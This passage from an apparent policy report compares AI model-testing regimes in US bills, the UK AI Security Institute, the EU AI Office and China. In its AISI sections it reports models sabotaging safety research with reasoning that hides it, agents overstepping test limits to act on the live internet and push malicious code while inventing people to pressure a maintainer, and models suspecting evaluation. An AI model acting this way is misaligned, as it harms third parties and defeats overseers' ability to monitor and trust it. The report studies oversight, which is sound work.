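Two Senate proposals fall between the House bills. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework, without legislative text, under which NIST would set standards and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide as saying that national security experts would test whether models help with biological or nuclear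 weapons, while outside testers would look for agents that deceive their operators or escape. Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, part of a framework he released in July, would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models. It would also prohibit software meant to get around safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

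Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace a government review. He is right about clearances for reviews involving weapons, but a reviewer checking whether an agent disables its own monitoring needs access to the agent and its logs far more than a clearance.

Recent events have weakened the case that private testers can't get that access. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, and that Altman quickly made the same commitment. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It compared them to examiners who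 work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Unlike bank examiners, who work for public authorities with legal powers, METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Either company could change the terms. The FRONTIER Act would legally require the largest developers to provide this access, which is a strong point in its favour.

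Finding enough qualified assessors is a harder problem. METR appears in both companies' arrangements, and six people are not many for a company of Anthropic's size. If every very large developer needed a licensed assessor in the same year, they would compete for the same few specialists. The NSA is far larger, but it would also need many of those specialists and can't easily match what developers pay.

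A private assessor also has a conflict of interest if it depends on the company it assesses for its fees. The July bill leaves the detailed conflict rules to the department. It also gives licensed assessors almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few organisations might take the job without that immunity, but it gives assessors one less reason to be careful. The main penalty left is the loss of a licence. The department must revoke an assessor's licence if models it has verified lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and proposed a good remedy. This should make assessors more willing to criticise their clients, but the department would hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only three assessors.

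The government has conflicts of interest too. The NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, and the White House has already stopped CAISI from publishing. A private assessor that must publish its findings is harder to silence than an office whose staff answer to the president.

The NSA could probably start sooner, since it already reviews models under Order 14409, while licensed private assessors would need new rules and new organisations. Once both systems were running, the private assessors would delay releases less than the NSA, because they could follow a model through training instead of waiting until the model was finished.

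The Senate aide's division of labour is therefore better than either House bill alone. Congress could pass both bills, but it would have to reconcile them. The FRONTIER Act would invalidate any other federal restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorising it expressly referred to the emergency section. A developer could use that clause to resist the NSA's most urgent recommendations.

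### Prospects in the next Congress

Like S. 2938, both House bills will lapse on 3 January. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received both bills, and her party will have at least 259 seats in the House, so she could probably pass a new version there without Republican help. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may have to try this, because Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

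His absence would matter more in the Senate, where Democrats will be short of 60 votes, and at the White House, which wants a single, light national standard. The change that satisfies Democrats also removes what the industry most wanted from a federal law, relief from state rules. Senators have shown little willingness to grant that relief without getting something in return. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

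Gottheimer's bill might attract fewer opponents in Congress because he has a Republican partner and, according to published accounts, the bill places no requirements on the states. But it conflicts directly with the president's preference for voluntary testing. Other members want to go much further than a 60-day review. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

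Democrats have not decided which committees will write this legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Cantwell could soon chair the Commerce Committee and Warner the Intelligence Committee, where each would be well placed to turn a framework into a bill.

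## The UK AI Security Institute

Both House bills would give their testers legal powers over developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such powers, and no British law requires companies to give it access to their models, but they have mostly chosen to do so. By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, so its record is a fair guide to how much testing a government can do when companies cooperate voluntarily.

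### Inside the prime minister's office

AISI is part of a government department, not an independent agency. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded that department, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*, and responsibility for the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The same office houses a new AI Taskforce, which is meant to spread AI through public services and increase growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and also speaks for the institute. Having one office both promote AI and oversee its testing creates a conflict similar to the one some members of Congress see in CAISI's place in the Commerce Department.

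The institute's closeness to the prime minister also has advantages. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them on the current course, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. CAISI's measurements seem to have had much less effect on the decisions about Fable 5.

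The institute had links to the security agencies before the move. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, among the institute's partners, and announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Later that year GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became the institute's interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Henry de Zoete now runs the institute.

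AISI has far more money than CAISI. Comparisons in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) and by Transformer imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year, and Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for the spending, so it is unclear how much the yearly budget will grow.

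### Access by consent

Under voluntary agreements, the major developers let AISI test models before deployment. For tests of hacking ability, AISI can have the developer switch off the model's cyber filters to measure what the model can do without them. In return, the developer learns about weaknesses before attackers find them.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although American testers had received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. De Zoete told MPs that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

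Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI could still receive a model between the American review and the launch, but when a launch is close, a delay of a few weeks has much the same effect as a refusal.

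On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a resumption after an American block on foreign testers, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so it had access to Anthropic's models again by the autumn. Narayan was confident that access would continue but said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

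AISI therefore needs both the developer's consent and the tolerance of the US government, which has its own reasons to see a powerful hacking tool before its allies do.

### From access to publication: Claude Mythos

The first Mythos model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, illustrates how the process works when everyone cooperates. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have Mythos before its release.

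Much of the testing concerned hacking. AISI judged Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. It also estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The faster rate amounts to eightfold growth in a year, up from a little less than threefold.

The institute also tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. In one version, testers gave the model unfinished work, including text it had not written, and let it continue. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that the preview version of Mythos sabotaged the work in 7% of these cases, compared with 0% to 4% for the other models. In most of the Mythos cases, the model's written reasoning did not match what it did. This is worrying because people who supervise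 AI agents often rely on reading their reasoning. The test starts the model in an artificial position, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often Mythos would sabotage work in normal use.

About a week after Anthropic's announcement, ministers cited the main cyber findings in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* as a reason for companies to improve their defences.

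The testing's effect on the model is harder to establish. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, but it had its own test results and might have done so without AISI's. Anthropic's safety documents credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities, which is a clearer contribution. Finding specific flaws that a developer can fix is probably the most useful thing AISI does for companies. Its warning to everyone else may have mattered more, and it didn't depend on Anthropic changing anything.

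### What the tests can miss

AISI continued to evaluate Mythos after its release. In May it published new results showing that capability can rise between versions of the same model, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A test can therefore become out of date even if the model's name stays the same. Safeguards can also change after testing. Outsiders attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and in June Anthropic added a filter that those attacks had not covered.

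Time also limits testing. Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to review Mythos's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* attributes this partly to the difficulty of reproducing long tasks on a network in a short test. A government tester with two weeks has the same problem with longer tasks. It can run a hundred copies of a model at once, but if a problem appears only after ten days of continuous work, the tester has time to observe it only once in each copy.

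The institute therefore needs models earlier, and it explained in its letter to Burnham why this is becoming urgent. Inc. Russia (2026) summarises the letter's evidence, much of which comes from the developers' own estimates. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days. Companies increasingly use their strongest models this way for months before release, and may never release some of them. OpenAI told MPs in October that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. That was a responsible decision, but a rule requiring testing only before release would never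 apply to a model that is not released, however widely its developer had used it internally.

Even with enough time and early access, testers would have to deal with models that suspect they are being tested. An alignment evaluation gives a model the opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

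A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or behaving differently because of it. What the test results show depends on how often the model also suspects a test during ordinary work. If it nearly always does, it can't tell tests from ordinary work, and its conduct in tests is a reasonable guide to its conduct elsewhere. If it rarely does, a good result may mean only that it behaves well when it thinks someone is watching. The testers also depend on the model to write its suspicions down, so a later model that scored 20% might be less suspicious or might just mention its suspicions less often.

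Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* described oversight as a combination of audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. If audits become less reliable, the obvious remedy is to rely more on monitoring, which is also getting harder.

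### When the tester lost control of the test

In July 2026 AISI had an accident of its own while comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models on them 122 times in total, and in ten of those runs AI agents took 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

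In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with misbehaviour involved Mythos 5. It therefore went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. Both choices were common in the field, but the public cannot get the models in that form.

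AISI acknowledges in its account that a mistake in the instructions for some runs led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits, and that nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone. Staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier and gone unnoticed because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

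It was also unclear at first whether Mythos 5 had identified its targets as real. In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked no less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be an effect of the test.

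Other testers have made comparable mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that one of its partners built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a faulty set-up had connected it. In AISI's case the connection was intentional, which makes the lack of live monitoring harder to excuse.

A public body that asks for dangerous models with their protections removed has to contain them at least as well as their developers would. AISI now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access. It is adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution and live monitoring that can block actions outside the test. These measures are sensible, but AISI chose them itself and can relax them. It also planned to have METR review the incident independently. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking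 during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded mildly, calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. A less patient developer could have stopped sharing models, and AISI would have had no legal way to make it continue.

### Who holds the institute to account

AISI is part of a department, so it answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. Burnham has created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, audits the Cabinet Office's accounts and can investigate whether the institute gives value for money. Its auditors are well suited to checking how AISI spends an extra £120 million, but not to judging the quality of a test of a model's biology skills.

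Select committees, the groups of MPs that scrutinise government, have asked the more searching questions, but they haven't always found it easy. Liam Byrne, who chairs what is now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, needed a meeting with the institute to finish an inquiry. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained to de Zoete that the institute had left a request for the meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. It then proposed a date in the conference recess, when MPs would be unavailable.

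The reorganisation has complicated parliamentary scrutiny. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, but the committee that knows most about it is formally tasked with examining the business department. MPs can still question Narayan because he holds posts in both departments.

No one has a duty to report to Parliament on AISI's work. In February 2025 Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses updated on it, without saying how often, and left the post later that year. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is to be published regularly and is not meant to make policy recommendations. The report contains a lot of information about what AI systems can do, but an MP assessing the programme would need other information, such as which models AISI asked for and did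 not get, how long it had to test each model, and which weaknesses developers left unfixed.

Publication also depends on the government in office. The letter of 29 November became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. A prime minister who disliked its message could have kept it private, much as the White House kept CAISI's reports private in June.

### Whether to give it a legal basis

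AISI has no statute of its own, and the government has not promised it one. According to eWeek, an AI bill that the Labour government planned after taking office in 2024 would have made the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025) gave the Lords much the same answer three months later, in a reply also titled *AI Security Institute*.

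The government's tone has changed more than its policy in 2026. In September it declined to support a bill banning superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government is considering ways to identify and report serious AI incidents under a cyber security bill now in the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On the day of Narayan's speech, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements.

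MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are pressing for stronger measures. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, controls on the use of models inside companies, and a power to order a stop. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, which would be mid-January. Burnham's most recent position still relies on voluntary cooperation. He wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* offers companies AISI's help with evaluating their models.

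The best argument for compulsory access is that the models AISI most needs to see may be the ones developers would rather not show. The institute can't insist on seeing a model that a company is already using internally, or on having another fortnight to test when the first results look bad. A company under commercial pressure could allow less time for testing each time without formally refusing.

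The first argument against compulsory access is that OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a developer could respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. If the White House told a company to withhold a model that British law required it to hand over, the company would almost certainly obey the White House. Compulsory access would therefore not have solved the problem in September. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be easier to compel, but it is one of the companies that already cooperate.

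Compelling companies to cooperate might also reduce the information AISI receives. Its letter to Burnham drew on information that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared about how much of their research AI now does. Few legislators would have thought to demand those figures in 2024, and a company's lawyers are likely to tell a regulator less than its researchers tell other researchers. This argument is weaker for information that companies have a reason to hide, since they would not have shared it voluntarily.

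Parliament could give AISI a legal basis without giving it compulsory powers, though much of the debate treats the two as one decision. A short Act could establish the institute in law, protect its right to publish, hold it to outside standards for containing the models it tests, and require a yearly report to a named committee on the access it requested and received. None of this would need the consent of developers or the US government, and it would not give companies a new reason to be guarded. Parliament could later add a reserve power to demand access, starting with models that companies offer in Britain, where the government has the most leverage.

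## The EU AI Office: legal power to evaluate, without approval before release

The European Union has the legal power that AISI lacks. Under the 2024 AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a frontier model, test it, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission does this work through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. But the Act doesn't make developers wait for a test before release, so the Office may not examine a model until months after it goes on sale, or may never examine it.

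In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the articles on developers' duties for general-purpose models (51 to 55), the Commission's powers over those developers (88 to 94) or the fines (101).

### What developers must do

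All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The European Commission says it can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as its capabilities, number of users or access to tools. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

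A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. Companies plan their training runs in advance, so the notice should usually arrive well before launch. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

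The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. However, the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the limit lags a year behind a company's revenue. In the same months of 2025, Anthropic earned about a thirteenth as much.

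### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined at the time, but the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

A company that signs the safety part of the Code agrees to write a framework for managing systemic risk and give it to the AI Office. For each new model, it also writes a report on its evaluations, its safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must normally also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Office held a workshop on which evaluators should count as qualified and independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements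 for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases the company may send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. A developer could submit its report an hour before release and still comply with the Code. The Office doesn't have to reply, and the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code therefore doesn't require approval before release, but it gives the Office far more information at launch than Order 14409 guarantees to any American agency.

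The Omnibus also clarified the Code's limited legal status. It removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through a binding regulation, and its preamble states that companies are not presumed to comply with the law because they follow a code. A signatory can use the Code to show how it meets its duties, but the Office may still find that the signatory has broken the law. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

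### An Article 92 evaluation

The Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If those fail, the European Commission can use *Article 91* to demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance.

The Office's next step is to evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as amended, allows this if the information is insufficient to judge compliance or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risk. The Office can investigate systemic risk without suspecting that the company has broken a rule.

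A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an investigation by issuing a "qualified alert" that a model poses a specific risk. The alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. The Office may refuse that request, and an alert doesn't oblige it to evaluate anything.

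Before an evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. It may also ask the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request for access that states the legal basis, purpose, deadline and fines for refusing.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers' access may include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and anything else the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which stops the company from learning the test questions.

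The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, from the scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the company under evaluation may object to its evaluators. This could be awkward, because organisations with the right skills, such as METR, already work with the developers. However, the Commission doesn't have to exclude everyone who has had such a contract.

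Article 92 sets no pass mark for an evaluation and no deadline for finishing it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request better safeguards under Article 93. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A company that ignores a request risks a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

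These steps take time. Suppose a model goes on sale on 1 March. The Office asks for information in April, finds the reply insufficient in May, gets access in June and finishes testing in August. Customers would have been using the model for five months by then. If the company had published the weights, a recall would achieve very little.

### Whether the Commission can stop a launch

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act before a model is launched. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the company has infringed the Act.

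This still differs from an approval requirement, because the company can launch unless the Commission intervenes. The Commission would also need enough information to intervene in time, which is difficult if it receives the model report on launch day.

The power may also not survive a legal challenge. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in the details of a law, not add powers to it. The Commission could argue that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. A company facing a long delay to a major product would have good reason to challenge the power in court.

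### What the Office has done since August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

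Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. Many of the requests went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, an issue that has little to do with dangerous capabilities. The other set asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models in use.

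The documents' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead. The Omnibus created a simple request for AI systems (products built on models), which a company may decline to answer. Article 91 has no such option for the models themselves, so the developer must supply what the Commission asks for.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

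Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient. If their formal replies are also insufficient, the Office will have grounds for an Article 92 evaluation. The only enforcement steps reported by early December were requests for information.

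### The dispute over unreleased models

The investigation may show whether the Act covers what a company does with a model before launch. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt it does, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before launch. If the lawyers are right, the Office has little more power over an unreleased model than AISI has.

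The Commission has some good arguments on the other side. The duty to notify can begin while a company is still training a model, so the Act clearly applies to part of development. OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, although a cautious company might report an incident that it believed fell outside the law. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent that has escaped from a test doesn't fit that definition well.

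The lawyers' reading seems stronger for a model that a company never sells than for one already on the market, whose developer has continuing duties to manage its risks. A company could still use a powerful model internally for months without the Office having a clear right to examine it.

Before its powers took effect, the Commission could do little to get access to a model. After Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in April, the Commission met the company four or five times without getting access, although AISI had already tested the model. A Commission spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative.

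Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after the selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The access may have helped Europe's cyber defences, but it came too late to inform the original release.

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. This is true for models on the EU market, but a developer can avoid the duty by keeping a model out of Europe. The White House has asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, which suggests that the US government might encourage this.

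### Forty people and a growing job

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, citing Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Forty people can read model reports and question developers, but they would struggle to run several in-depth evaluations at once.

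The Office therefore needs outside help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, whose role includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and the Commission says one part of the contract covers the safety and security of AI agents.

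The Omnibus has added to the Office's work by making it the sole supervisor of many AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget process, so it doesn't guarantee any money.

### What Parliament and Council will hear

The Act has no expiry date, but Article 112 contains review clauses, which the Omnibus left unchanged. The table, based on the European Commission's *Article 112*, lists the reports that the Commission must submit to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

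| Due by | Subject | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Every year while the delegation of power lasts | Whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | Yearly |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Changes to high-risk areas, transparency rules and the system of supervision | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Every four years |
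| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including whether enforcement needs a separate EU agency | Every four years |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked (also goes to the EU's Economic and Social Committee) | No |

The 2028 report on the AI Office is the most relevant to testing, but it comes two years after enforcement began, and the Commission will be judging its own department. Article 112 doesn't require any of these reports to state how many models the Office evaluated, how long it took or which developers resisted. Parliament would have to ask for this information, as one of its members did for the staffing numbers.

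### A power that renews itself

Article 97 of the Act gives the Commission power, for five years from 1 August 2024, to amend parts of the Act through delegated acts, which are regulations it can adopt without a new law. The power covers the 10²⁵ threshold, the criteria for designating other models and the documentation that developers must keep.

The Commission must report on the power by about 1 November 2028, nine months before the period ends. Parliament or the Council then has until about 1 May 2029 to oppose an extension. If neither does, the power continues until 2034, and the same process repeats every five years. The Omnibus kept this arrangement and added two powers with their own five-year period from 27 July 2026, but neither concerns frontier models.

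Under Article 97, the Commission's power continues if legislators do nothing, which is the opposite of how an ordinary sunset clause works. If S. 2938 became law in January 2027 and Congress could not agree on renewal, the testing programme would close in January 2034. The Commission, however, would keep its power until August 2034 if Parliament and the Council were too divided to act in spring 2029.

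Either institution can block the extension alone or revoke the power at any time. Either can also object to an individual delegated act before it takes effect. But revocation by Parliament requires a majority of all its members (361 of 720), so a member's absence has the same effect as a vote against revocation.

An objection would also do much less than a sunset clause, because it would end only the Commission's power to update the threshold. The threshold, the developers' duties and Article 92 would stay in force. If 10²⁵ operations proved too high or too low after an objection, Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law to change it, much as Congress would under S. 2938.

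## China's security assessment before public launch

China already requires official approval before public launch, a requirement the EU left out of the AI Act. A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China must assess it, let officials test it, and obtain a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The tests mainly look for content that the Chinese state prohibits, so the scheme is better evidence of the work and delay that approval involves than of how to detect dangerous capabilities.

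### How a filing rule became an approval requirement

Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the government issued in July 2023, requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation on CYRILLA, a database of digital law, and this includes most public chatbots. The Measures don't cover research or business tools that never reach the public, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything.

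Article 17 borrows its filing procedure from an earlier rule on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch, and it does not mention approval. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the regulator added a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI without first writing it into law. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024.

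Scholars have disagreed about whether the process amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies merely had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought the system was closer to licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for products aimed at the public.

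### From the form to the filing number

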